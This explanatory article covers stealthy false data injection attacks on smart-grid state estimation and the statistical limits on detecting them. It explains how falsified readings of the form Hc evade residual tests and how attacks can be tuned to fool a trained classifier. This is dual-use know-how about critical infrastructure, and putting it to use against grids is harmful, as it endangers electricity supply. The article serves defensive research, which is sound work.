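# Detecting covert data-integrity attacks on smart grids with feature selection and isolation forests

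## How a control center checks its measurements

An electric power grid carries electricity from power stations to consumers, first over high-voltage transmission lines and then over lower-voltage distribution lines. Utilities can store only a small part of what they generate, so control center staff watch the network around the clock to keep generation matched to consumption from minute to minute. A smart grid is a power grid with a two-way communications network. Meters and sensors throughout the system send data to the control center's computers, and the control center sends commands back to the equipment.

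An intruder can therefore mislead the operators by altering the reports without touching the equipment. Crude alterations mostly fail because control centers have long checked their measurements for errors. A covert data-integrity attack falsifies grid measurements in a way that this standard check cannot detect. Papers also call this a "stealthy false data injection" or "covert cyber deception assault". Researchers have proposed catching such attacks with machine learning, including the isolation forest, which scores a sample by how easily random cuts separate it from the others. Judging those proposals requires some understanding of the standard check, which begins with the meters.

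### From the meter to the control room

Engineers describe a transmission grid as a set of buses joined by branches. A bus is a junction, usually in a substation, where lines, generators and loads meet, and a branch is a line or a transformer. Meters record voltages, the power flowing along branches, and the net power entering the network at each bus (a power injection). Other sensors report whether each circuit breaker is open or closed.

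*A Survey of Anomaly Detection Methods for Power Grids* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2023) describes several routes by which these readings travel. In a substation, a remote terminal unit collects readings from nearby devices and sends them to the control center's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. A separate wide-area system collects readings at a higher rate from phasor measurement units. *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (Irfan, Sadighian and colleagues, 2023) explains that these units use satellite timing to sample voltages and currents at distant places simultaneously. Smart meters on customers' premises report consumption through a third network. According to Madabhushi and Dewri, the remote terminal units and related field devices lack authentication and encryption, so a control center often cannot tell from a message alone whether somebody changed it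 in transit.

The readings feed the energy management system, the set of programs operators use to monitor and control the grid. One of these programs, the state estimator, calculates the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus from the readings and a model of the network. The angle is the timing offset of the alternating voltage at a bus relative to a reference bus, and differences in angle drive power from one bus to another. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's bulk power system, describes the estimate as the base case for other programs in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates failures, such as the loss of a line, so that operators can act before an overload. Optimal power flow, which sets generator output, also relies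 on the estimate. According to the publisher's description of Monticelli's *State Estimation in Electric Power Systems*, many market decisions rely on it too.

Control centers sometimes lose these tools. NERC counted 220 reported events from 2018 to 2020 in which a control center lost some function for at least 30 minutes, and 103 of them involved the state estimator or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. These outages are a poor guide to the effects of false data, because operators who know they have lost the estimate can turn to backup procedures and call their neighbors, while operators who trust a wrong estimate have no reason to do so.

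### Estimating the state

State estimation is the calculation by which a control center infers the condition of the whole network from many noisy readings. Its simplest form, the linear or "DC" model, is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown state variables, which in this model are the voltage angles at every bus except the reference bus. H is an m-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in reading i when angle j increases by one unit. Engineers calculate H from the network's layout and the reactances of its lines. The list of m measurement errors is e, and these errors are usually assumed to be independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ for meter i.

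Despite its name, the DC approximation describes a grid that runs on alternating current. The approximation sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value, ignores line resistance and treats differences in voltage angle as small. The power on a line is then the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance. The full AC model is z = h(x) + e, where h contains products of voltages with sines and cosines of the angles. A computer solves it by repeating the linear calculation, with H recalculated each round, until the answer settles.

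There must be more readings than unknowns for any of this to serve as a check. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated an AC estimator with 72 measurements for 27 state variables, a ratio of about 2.7, which they place within the range of academic test systems and of figures reported for utilities. With that much redundancy no state fits every reading exactly, and the estimator picks the best compromise. It minimizes

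J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

which is the sum of squared mismatches, each weighted by the precision of its meter. In the linear model the minimum has a closed form, the weighted least-squares estimate:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/σᵢ², and the superscript T marks a transpose. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the measured and estimated readings, with one entry per meter. The standard estimator is static, meaning it uses only the latest set of readings, so a reading that is odd compared with ten minutes earlier passes as long as it agrees with the other current readings.

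### The residual test

The residual test raises an alarm when readings differ too much from what the estimated state implies. The test has two usual forms, which control software often runs in sequence. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), one detects that bad data exist, and the other identifies the meter responsible.

If the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct, the minimized sum J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. This distribution gives the threshold that J(x̂) would exceed only 1% of the time with uncorrupted readings, and the control center raises an alarm when J(x̂) is above it.

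Control centers identify bad readings with normalized residuals. A bad reading pulls the estimate toward itself, by an amount that depends on where the meter sits in the network, so the raw residual is a poor guide to the size of the error. The software therefore divides each residual by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of Ω = W⁻¹ − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹Hᵀ. If the largest result in absolute value exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software flags that meter's reading as suspect, discards it, and estimates again, repeating the process until no alarm remains. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes this procedure and the alternative of correcting the reading instead of discarding it.

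In a small example, three identical meters read the same quantity, each with a noise level of 0.1. That quantity is the only unknown, so H is a column of three ones, and the weighted least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. Three readings and one unknown give two degrees of freedom, for which the 99% chi-square threshold is 9.2.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Test statistic J | Largest normalized residual |
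|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10.1, 9.9, 13.0 | 11.0 | −0.9, −1.1, 2.0 | 602 | 24.5 |

In the first row the squared residuals add up to 0.02, and dividing by the noise variance of 0.01 gives 2, well below 9.2. In the second row they add up to 6.02, which gives 602. The third meter is off by 3.0, but its residual is only 2.0 because its error raised the average by 1.0. That shift also increased the residuals of the two accurate meters. The normalized residuals are 11.0, 13.5 and 24.5, so the largest still belongs to the third meter. Without its reading, the estimate returns to 10.0 and the alarm clears.

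The check is weaker with fewer meters. If only two meters read the quantity, and they show 10.0 and 13.0, the statistic is 450 and the alarm sounds, but the two normalized residuals are equal, so they don't show which meter is wrong. With a single meter, the residual is always zero. The check measures only whether readings agree, so if all three meters' readings had risen by 3.0 together, the residuals would not have changed. Covert attacks exploit this by changing readings in ways that keep them consistent with each other.

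Untampered data can also trigger an alarm. The 99% threshold implies one false alarm in a hundred snapshots even when the test's assumptions hold, and they hold only roughly. Hoque and colleagues gave all their simulated meters the same noise level and listed this as a limitation, since real voltage, flow and injection meters differ. The network model may also be out of date. NERC warns that if engineers don't update it promptly when a line or generator enters or leaves service, the programs can return wrong solutions or none. Operators can therefore conclude from an alarm that the readings and the model disagree, but they still have to find out why.

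### Learned detectors

A learned anomaly detector is a program that can work without the grid equations. It derives a scoring rule from past measurements, applies the rule to new ones and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Each sample is usually a snapshot of the readings at one moment, and each reading is a feature, or input to the detector. With enough snapshots, the detector can learn the grid's statistical profile, which consists of the normal range of each reading and the way the readings vary together as loads and generation change the operating point (the grid's condition at a given moment).

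Supervised detectors train on samples labelled as normal or attacked and learn a rule that separates the two groups. Unsupervised detectors receive samples without labels and give the highest scores to those that differ most from the rest. Semi-supervised detectors typically train on normal data alone. Madabhushi and Dewri counted 69 papers with unsupervised methods, 48 with semi-supervised and 39 with supervised ones among 190 papers on anomaly detection in power grids, and a paper could fall into more than one category.

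The choice between supervised and unsupervised detection matters because labelled attacks are scarce. *Covert Cyber Assault Detection in Smart Grid Networks Utilizing Feature Selection* (2018) proposed one detector of each kind, both based on distances between samples. The supervised one needs examples of attacks, and if these come from a simulation, it learns whatever attacks the simulation's designers thought of. An unsupervised detector doesn't need labelled examples, but it relies on a cruder assumption, that attacks look unusual and that unusual snapshots are attacks. It can therefore mistake a storm or a line outage for an attack.

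### Scoring a detector

Testing a detector on data with known answers gives four counts: attacked samples flagged (true positives) and missed (false negatives), and normal samples flagged (false positives) and passed (true negatives). The common performance measures are calculated from these counts.

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacked samples that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that it flags.
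- Precision is the share of flagged samples that really carry an attack.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the area under a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

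Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test data, which makes papers hard to compare. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 of 10,000 snapshots carry an attack. It flags 90 attacked snapshots and 495 normal ones, for a precision of 15% and an F1 of 0.26. On a test set that is half attacked, the same detector has a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Accuracy, the share of all samples that a detector gets right, is an even worse guide. On the first data set, a program that never raises an alarm scores 99%, while the detector scores 95%.

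AUC does not change with the share of attacks, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce more false alarms than any control room would tolerate. At one snapshot a minute, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 72 false alarms a day. Hoque and colleagues focus on the detection rate for each type of attack, the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, and the delay before detection, and use the averaged F1 as a summary. Those seem the right priorities for operators who have to respond to the alarms.

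### The test grids

Nearly all the experiments in this field run on the IEEE test systems, a family of standard simulated networks that researchers name by their number of buses. Irfan and colleagues, who reviewed more than forty papers on detecting and locating false data, found the 14-bus and 118-bus systems the most popular and listed the sizes:

| IEEE system | Lines and transformers | Generators |
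|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 20 | 5 |
| 30-bus | 41 | 6 |
| 39-bus | 46 | 10 |
| 57-bus | 80 | 7 |
| 118-bus | 186 | 54 |
| 300-bus | 411 | 69 |

Several of these networks are old. Christie's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999) describes part of the American Electric Power network in the Midwest as of February 1962, and the University of Washington's *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case* dates the 118-bus system to December 1962. The data were meant for power-flow studies, which calculate the flows on a network from its loads and generation, not for security research. Christie typed in much of the data from repeated photocopies, and warned in *57 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1993) that some line impedances were hard to read and might be wrong. Neither the 14-bus nor the 57-bus case includes limits on how much a line may carry, so researchers studying overloads have to add their own.

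A misread impedance does less harm to detector tests than one might expect, because researchers normally use the same figures to generate the readings and to build H. Sharing the figures distorts the tests more, because the estimator's model then fits the simulated grid perfectly, which no control center can count on.

Researchers produce data by assigning loads to the buses, solving the power flow, adding meter noise, and then falsifying some of the snapshots. Irfan and colleagues found that most papers did this with MATPOWER, a free power-flow package, and several took their loads from records of the New York grid operator. They named the lack of tests in real environments or on genuine attack data as the main shortcoming of most of this research. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) and *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts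 Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) still cite security restrictions on real attack data as the reason for making their own. The shortage extends beyond power grids. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 83 industrial-control security datasets, of which 15.7% came from real operations.

Even the normal snapshots in such data reflect the researcher's choices. Hoque and colleagues drew the bus angles at random for their linear 14-bus experiments. For the AC version, they gave every load the same slow cycle, with its own offset and some random fluctuation. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering* started from real load measurements at five-minute intervals and interpolated them to one minute. About four in five of its normal load values are therefore computed from neighboring measurements, and they probably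 vary more smoothly than real demand.

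## What makes a data-integrity attack covert

The residual test responds to disagreement among readings, so whether it detects a false reading depends on what the other meters show. The earlier example of three identical meters, each with a noise level of 0.1, is enough to distinguish four cases. Suppose the quantity they measure is now about 10 and has stayed between 9 and 11 in all available records. The test raises an alarm if the statistic J reaches 9.2.

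| Case | Readings | J | Residual test | Every reading between 9 and 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty meter | 10.1, 9.9, 13.0 | 602 | Alarm | No |
| Crude change to one reading | 10.1, 9.9, 10.5 | 18.7 | Alarm | Yes |
| Change that agrees with the grid equations | 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 2 | Pass | No |
| Change that also resembles past data | 10.6, 10.4, 10.5 | 2 | Pass | Yes |

If a meter fails and its reading jumps to 13.0, that reading is inconsistent with neighboring meters' readings. The same is true if an intruder raises a reading to 10.5, even though 10.5 would be ordinary on another day. The test cannot distinguish a fault from tampering, but it doesn't need to for this purpose, because the software discards the inconsistent reading in either case.

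The rise of 3.0 in all three readings passes a check of the snapshot alone, but a program that compared the snapshot with past data could flag it, since the quantity has never been near 13. A rise of 0.5 in all three would pass both checks.

"Covert" can therefore mean two different things. An attack is *consistent* if its falsified readings agree with each other under the grid equations and so pass the residual test. It is *typical* if they also fit the grid's statistical profile. Most papers that call an attack stealthy or covert mean only that it is consistent.

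A typical attack is also nearly always consistent. Normal readings obey the grid equations up to noise, so falsified readings that match their joint distribution will too. The crude change in the table is inconsistent, and it is also atypical because three meters that measure the same thing almost never differ by that much, even though each reading falls in its normal range. However, a consistent attack can be very atypical, which gives learned detectors a chance to catch it.

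### Why the residual stays the same

Long before anyone worried about intruders, engineers knew that several bad readings can interact and make a good meter look like the worst one, and they developed methods to sort out such cases. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that these methods can miss deliberate falsification, though they had seemed suited to it. All of them detect bad data by checking whether the residual is large, and some false readings leave it unchanged. Much of the later work on these attacks starts from this result, a first version of which was presented at a conference in 2009.

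Their theorem concerns the linear model, z = Hx + e. Write a for the list of changes that an intruder makes to the readings, with a zero for each meter left alone. If the original readings z pass the residual test, the falsified readings z + a pass it too whenever a = Hc for some list c of n numbers. Here Hc is the change the meters would honestly report if the voltage angles had shifted by c. The proof takes two lines:

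x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

Adding Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by c and leaves the residual unchanged. In the three-meter example, H is a column of three ones, so Hc adds the same number to every reading, as in the last two rows of the table.

The attack leaves every entry of the residual unchanged, so the normalized residuals are unchanged too, and both forms of the test produce the same result as they would for the original readings. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects the falsified readings would also have rejected the originals. A better choice of weights doesn't help either, because W cancels out.

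Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on residuals from a simulated 14-bus grid and set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It caught 99% of crude changes, made without regard to the network, and 7% of changes of the form Hc, which is about what random alarms would catch. The typical residual was 0.0039 for both normal snapshots and those with Hc changes, and 0.068 for those with crude changes.

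### Consistent attacks can still be unusual

The theorem holds for any c, including values that imply a village is drawing as much power as a steelworks. Such readings would satisfy every equation in the model but would be unlike any in the utility's records.

Less absurd changes can also be unusual, because a grid uses only a small part of the range its equations allow. Loads tend to move in patterns, and the voltage angles and magnitudes follow the loads. Hoque and colleagues ran an estimator for the full nonlinear (AC) model on the 14-bus grid, which has 27 state variables, and found that six directions of variation were enough to describe the normal estimates. On a 118-bus grid with 235 state variables, eight were enough. They also found that, after scaling each variable by its normal variation, an average of 88% of the squared error from changing a single state variable lay outside those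 directions. An error of about 0.36 degrees in the angle they studied put the estimate more than three standard deviations from the normal pattern, but the residual tests did not detect it.

Those figures come from synthetic loads. Giving each load its own independent cycle hardly changed the number of directions, but a real grid also has storms, line switching and changing wind output. Its normal states probably spread more widely, which would make a false state harder to distinguish from them.

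An attacker who wants the false readings to look typical must give up most of the freedom the theorem allows, because the error has to resemble one of the few ways the grid normally varies. The attack can still do harm, for example by showing a plausible evening peak that isn't happening.

The literature on detectors sometimes blurs the two meanings. *Covert Cyber Assault Detection in Smart Grid Networks* justifies its distance-based method by arguing that attacked data violate Kirchhoff's laws (the rules for how currents and voltages add up in a circuit) and so should form their own clusters. Yet the same paper shows that the attack leaves the residual unchanged. The falsified readings, z + Hc, equal H(x + c) + e, which is an ordinary set of readings from a grid in a different state, so under the linear model they break no circuit law. If they do form a separate cluster, it must be because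 the false state x + c is unusual. Whether it is depends on which errors the researchers simulated and how varied they made the normal data.

### What the attack requires

The proof assumes that the intruder knows the network and can alter enough meters, and that the estimator uses the linear model. Liu and colleagues discussed the difficulty of each assumption, and later work has both strengthened and weakened their reservations.

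An intruder needs H, or some substitute for it, to make the readings agree. Liu and colleagues noted that H changes often because daily maintenance and unexpected outages alter the network's configuration, and that the current version normally exists only in the power company's control center. A stolen copy may therefore be out of date within a month.

An attacker with partial knowledge of the grid can be easier to detect than one with none. Hoque and colleagues varied how much of a falsification a simulated attacker could make consistent, from a naive change on a single branch to a complete fit. The residual test caught attackers in the middle of the range most easily, because they changed more readings by larger amounts and the parts that didn't fit left a large residual. Only complete knowledge brought the detection rate down to the false-alarm rate. This is good news for control centers,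 but the evidence comes from only one simulated 14-bus grid.

Other researchers doubt that the intruder needs the network model at all. Irfan and colleagues compared earlier surveys and found that several cover attackers with zero, partial and full knowledge. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, also describes proposed "blind" attacks that need little or no information about the grid's layout. Keeping the network model secret therefore hinders attackers but doesn't guarantee a utility's protection.

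To stay covert, an intruder has to alter every meter reading that depends on the false state, because any reading left unchanged will contradict the rest. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations, and Liu and colleagues called tampering with them "nontrivial". An intruder can also alter readings on their way to the control center, and the weak authentication that Madabhushi and Dewri described would make this easier.

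In simulations on the 300-bus system, Liu and colleagues found that inserting a chosen error into one state variable usually required compromising 10 of the 1,122 meters. The power on a line depends only on conditions at its two ends, so a local error changes only nearby readings. A large grid's size therefore protects it less than the total number of meters suggests. The same fact helps the defender, who can block a given false state by securing just one of the readings that would have to change with it.

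The most serious objection concerns the linear model, because operators generally run AC estimators. Liu and colleagues conceded that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate in large systems, where attacks based on it may have limited effect.

The power on a line with no resistance and nominal voltages is proportional to the sine of the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The linear model replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. If the angle rises from 0 to 10 degrees, the linear model gives an increase of 0.175 units and the sine gives 0.174, an error of well under 1%. If the angle rises from 30 to 40 degrees, the linear model still gives 0.175, but the sine gives only 0.143. Readings falsified according to the linear model would then overstate the increase by more than a fifth, and an AC estimator could not find a state that explained them. The changes in the readings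 needed for a given c depend on the operating point in the AC model, while in the linear model they are always the same.

For this reason, an attack that passes the linear check generally fails the AC one. The review of wide-area measurement systems summarizes a study that reached this conclusion. The study also found that an attacker who knows the state estimated by the operators' software can, in principle, falsify readings that satisfy the AC equations. The review adds that this estimate is difficult to obtain in practice.

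Hoque and colleagues tested both halves of the argument. They applied falsifications designed with the linear model to their AC estimator, and the chi-square test went on flagging them until the simulated attacker's knowledge of the network came to between 50% and 100%. Above that level some slipped under the threshold, so on a small grid the approximation error alone doesn't always give the attacker away. Then they assumed an attacker who knew the grid's state exactly and used the AC equations. The results were as clean as in the linear theory:

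| AC estimator | Chi-square statistic, normal and attacked | Alarm threshold | Largest normalized residual | Error in the target angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 43.6 | about 70 | 2.47 | 4.0° |
| 118-bus | 417 | 539 | 2.95 | 4.02° |

Both residuals are below the usual limit of 3, and the attack did not change them in either network. On the 14-bus grid, using the chi-square statistic to separate attacked from normal snapshots gave an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

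How much the attacker must know to achieve this is in dispute. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that residual tests can fail under the AC model whenever the falsified readings are consistent with the AC equations, and that this weakness does not depend on the attacker knowing the physical system in detail. The argument concerns what the test can detect in principle and leaves open how often an intruder could gather enough information in a working grid, where readings arrive late, equipment changes and the operators' model has errors of its own. Switching to an AC estimator makes a consistent attack harder, perhaps much harder, but does not remove the vulnerability that Liu and colleagues found.

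Even successfully falsified data does damage only if it influences someone's decision. Liu and colleagues pointed out that control center staff usually take part in those decisions, and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

### What has happened to real grids

The best-known attacks on power grids took place in Ukraine. In December 2015, intruders reached the control systems of distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to more than 200,000 customers. A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Both attacks caused outages by sending commands to equipment and did not depend on deceiving a state estimator.

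The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was also sabotage. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, it struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the intruders disabled remote terminal units, so distribution operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating and the national grid remained stable. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the intruders' data-erasing program. The UK and the EU have attributed the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

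This case is relevant to the premise about access to meters. The intruders had administrative access at dozens of connection points and had reached the devices that pass readings to the operator. They broke those devices, which they would have needed in working order to send false readings. They could have tried a subtler attack, at least locally, but showed no interest in it.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The intruders stopped industrial controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the equipment before customers lost heat or electricity. The analysis mentions no falsified measurements. Later that month, Zorz (2026) reported in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power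 plant offline for days* that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days.

None of these accounts describes false readings that misled a state estimator. The mathematical weakness that makes covert data-integrity attacks possible has been demonstrated, but there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone exploiting it on any grid. An intruder who wants an outage has simpler means, as the Ukrainian attacks showed, and these don't require a model of the network.

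The public record could be incomplete. Maintenance was under way at the second Polish plant on the day of the attack, and the company at first blamed the turbine shutdown on a contractor's engineers. It reported the event for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. If an attack that stops a turbine can be mistaken for a contractor's error, one that makes an estimate slightly wrong without setting off an alarm could easily go unreported.

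## What a learned detector can and cannot see

A learned detector can catch a covert attack only if the false readings differ from normal ones. The size of that difference sets a statistical limit on how well any detector can perform.

### Limits on single meters

The simplest way to compare readings with the past is to record each meter's normal range and raise an alarm when a reading falls outside it. This works poorly when the meters' readings move together.

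Suppose two neighboring suburbs each draw 100 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The same weather and working hours drive both loads, so their correlation is 0.98 and their difference has a standard deviation of only 2 MW. One snapshot shows 110 MW in one suburb and 92 MW in the other. Each reading is within one standard deviation of its average and would pass any reasonable limit, but the difference of 18 MW is nine times its standard deviation. The snapshot would also pass the residual test if the other readings agreed with these two, because no grid equation requires neighboring suburbs to use similar amounts of power.

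Factories have the same problem. JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, a teaching page from a statistical software company, plots 100 observations of two variables with a correlation of about 0.8. One observation is inside the limits on both single-variable charts but stands apart when the two variables are plotted together. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts for Measurement and Attribute Data* therefore treats a change in the correlation between two variables as a sign of trouble, just like a change in either average.

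Limits on individual readings can also raise too many alarms. If 72 readings were independent and each had limits three standard deviations from its average, about 18% of normal snapshots would break at least one limit.

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account when measuring how unusual a change is:

d = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

Here a is the list of changes to the readings, whose covariance matrix is Σ. If an intruder adds 10 MW to one suburb's reading and subtracts 10 MW from the other's, d is 10. Adding 10 MW to both gives a d of only about 1, because the two loads often rise together by that much. The plain distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 14 MW in both cases. Normal snapshots are typically that far from the average, so a detector that ignored correlations would struggle to detect either change.

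### The limit for any detector

Every detector, whatever its method, divides the possible snapshots into those it flags and those it passes. Let P be the distribution of normal snapshots, Q the distribution of attacked ones, and A the set that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set, so

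detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The bound holds for any algorithm and any amount of training data. If normal and attacked snapshots have the same distribution, a detector can do no better than raise alarms at random.

For example, suppose a detector has a single input that follows a bell curve, and an attack raises its mean by d standard deviations without changing the curve's width. The best detector flags every value above some threshold. Since 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, the best possible detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is Φ(d − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

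| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Total variation distance | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 99% | 95% |

When the means are three standard deviations apart, the general bound allows a detection rate of 92% with 5% false alarms, and the best detector reaches 91%. At half a standard deviation, the bound allows 25% at the same false alarm rate, but the best detector reaches 13%. The detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by the full total variation distance only when the threshold is midway between the means. At half a standard deviation, that threshold would cause false alarms on 40% of normal snapshots.

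The table also shows that AUC, which averages over thresholds, can make a detector look better than it is at low false-alarm rates. At a distance of two, the best detector has an AUC of 0.92 but misses more than a third of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and nearly two thirds at 1%.

*Data-Injection Attacks* (Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun, 2021) extends the calculation to whole snapshots. It assumes that the readings are jointly Gaussian and gives the operator every advantage, including exact knowledge of the change the attacker would make. The best detector compares how likely the snapshot is with and without that change. Its error rates depend only on the threshold and the Mahalanobis distance d, so the table applies here too. In the example of the two suburbs, opposite changes of 10 MW are almost certain to trigger an alarm. Equal changes in the same direction go undetected about three times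 in four when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

Real operators don't know which change to look for. If an operator monitors a single input and doesn't know whether an attack will raise or lower it, they have to check for both, and the detection rate for a distance of three falls from 91% to 85%. The loss grows with the number of inputs. If the operator doesn't know how an attack will change 20 independent readings, and the detector therefore adds up their squared deviations, it detects an attack of the same size about 36% of the time.

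*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026) states a version of the bound for families of distributions and credits it to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than a given margin, for every attack in a family and every kind of normal condition, only if every mixture of the attacks differs from every mixture of the normal conditions by more than that margin in total variation. The result requires a technical condition, which readings with Gaussian noise meet. Each new kind of normal day that a control center's detector must accept can therefore lower the limit on this margin but cannot raise it.

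### Why attacked readings might form a separate cluster

*Covert Cyber Assault Detection in Smart Grid Networks* claims that attacked data violate Kirchhoff's laws and so form their own cluster, but this holds only for changes that upset the power balance those laws require. Suppose 60 MW arrives at a bus on one line and leaves on two others, which carry 35 MW and 25 MW. If an intruder raises the 35 to 45, the readings show more power leaving the bus than arriving, which violates the balance. If the intruder also raises the 60 to 70, the balance holds again. A covert attack keeps every such balance, so the claim covers only the attacks that the residual test already catches.

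If covert attacks do form a cluster, it must be because they imply unusual states. In the paper, the error in the state can be any non-zero vector, and an arbitrary error will often imply a pattern of loads that doesn't occur on any normal day.

Other experiments fit this explanation. *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015) was an early report that statistical learning could detect attacks that the residual test misses. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) tested a neural network that compresses each snapshot and reconstructs it. After training on normal data, the network reconstructs unfamiliar readings less accurately, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. In one test, a false drop in the loads at 14:00 raised the error from 0.00044 to 0.00075, enough to cross the detection threshold.

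Overall, that detector raised false alarms on 3.5% of normal samples and missed 6.4% of attacked ones. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 0.90, so the bound implies that the total variation distance between the normal and attacked data was roughly 0.90 or more. Nearly all the simulated attacks were therefore far from normal operation, and the detector's results are encouraging only if real attackers would choose similar attacks.

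Hoque and colleagues generated 1,200 normal snapshots of the 14-bus grid by drawing voltage angles at random, and 1,200 attacked ones consistent with the linear model. A random forest, a supervised classifier that combines many decision trees, learned to tell the two apart using only the readings. Its F1, averaged over the normal and attacked classes, was 0.95 across 15 different train-test splits. Much of what the forest learned is probably that attacked states are more widely spread, because the attack adds a random error to an already random state.

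They then simulated an attacker who picked false states that this particular forest would score as normal. The falsified readings still satisfied the grid equations, and in the run they plotted, the averaged F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. The same physical laws applied in both tests, but the attacks in the first happened to be easy to tell from normal operation.

### Small attacks and variable loads

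In the calculation by Esnaola and colleagues, the covariance matrix of the readings is

Σ = HΣₓHᵀ + σ²I

where Σₓ is the covariance of the state, σ² is the variance of the meter noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variation that changing loads and generation cause. The residual test removes that term and compares a change with the noise alone. For a consistent attack this leaves nothing to find, so a learned detector has to compare the change with both terms.

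Suppose a consistent attack shifts a single meter reading by 10 MW, and the meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 MW. If changes in load normally vary the reading with a standard deviation of 3 MW, the shift is 3.2 standard deviations of the total variation, and the best detector catches it 94% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. If the load variation is 20 MW instead, the shift is half a standard deviation and the best detector catches it 13% of the time. A better meter hardly helps in the second case, since even a perfect one would leave the 20 MW of normal variation.

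A detector that reads many meters can do better than this, because loads and generation do not vary independently. As the two suburbs showed, even a modest change can stand out if it breaks the usual pattern. But when operating conditions vary more, more patterns become usual and fewer changes stand out. Fast-changing wind and solar output has this effect, as does anything else that weakens the links between readings.

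Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that normal variation can hide a large difference between real and falsified readings. They studied attacks that neural networks generate from past readings. These networks reproduce the effects of changing loads but smooth away much of the meter noise, which they cannot predict. If load changes give a reading a variance of 400, and noise adds 1 to real readings but only 0.1 to generated ones, the total variances are 401 and 400.1. Few detectors working on raw readings would pick up this 0.2% difference. The residual contains only the noise, so its variance differs tenfold.

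The ordinary residual test still missed these attacks, because it flags only residuals that are too large, and these attacks produced unusually small ones. A version that also flagged unusually small residuals detected up to 99% of the attacks on the 14-bus and 118-bus systems, at about the same false-alarm rate. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to this check. The check also does not apply to the classic attack that adds a consistent change to genuine readings, because that attack leaves the noise unchanged.

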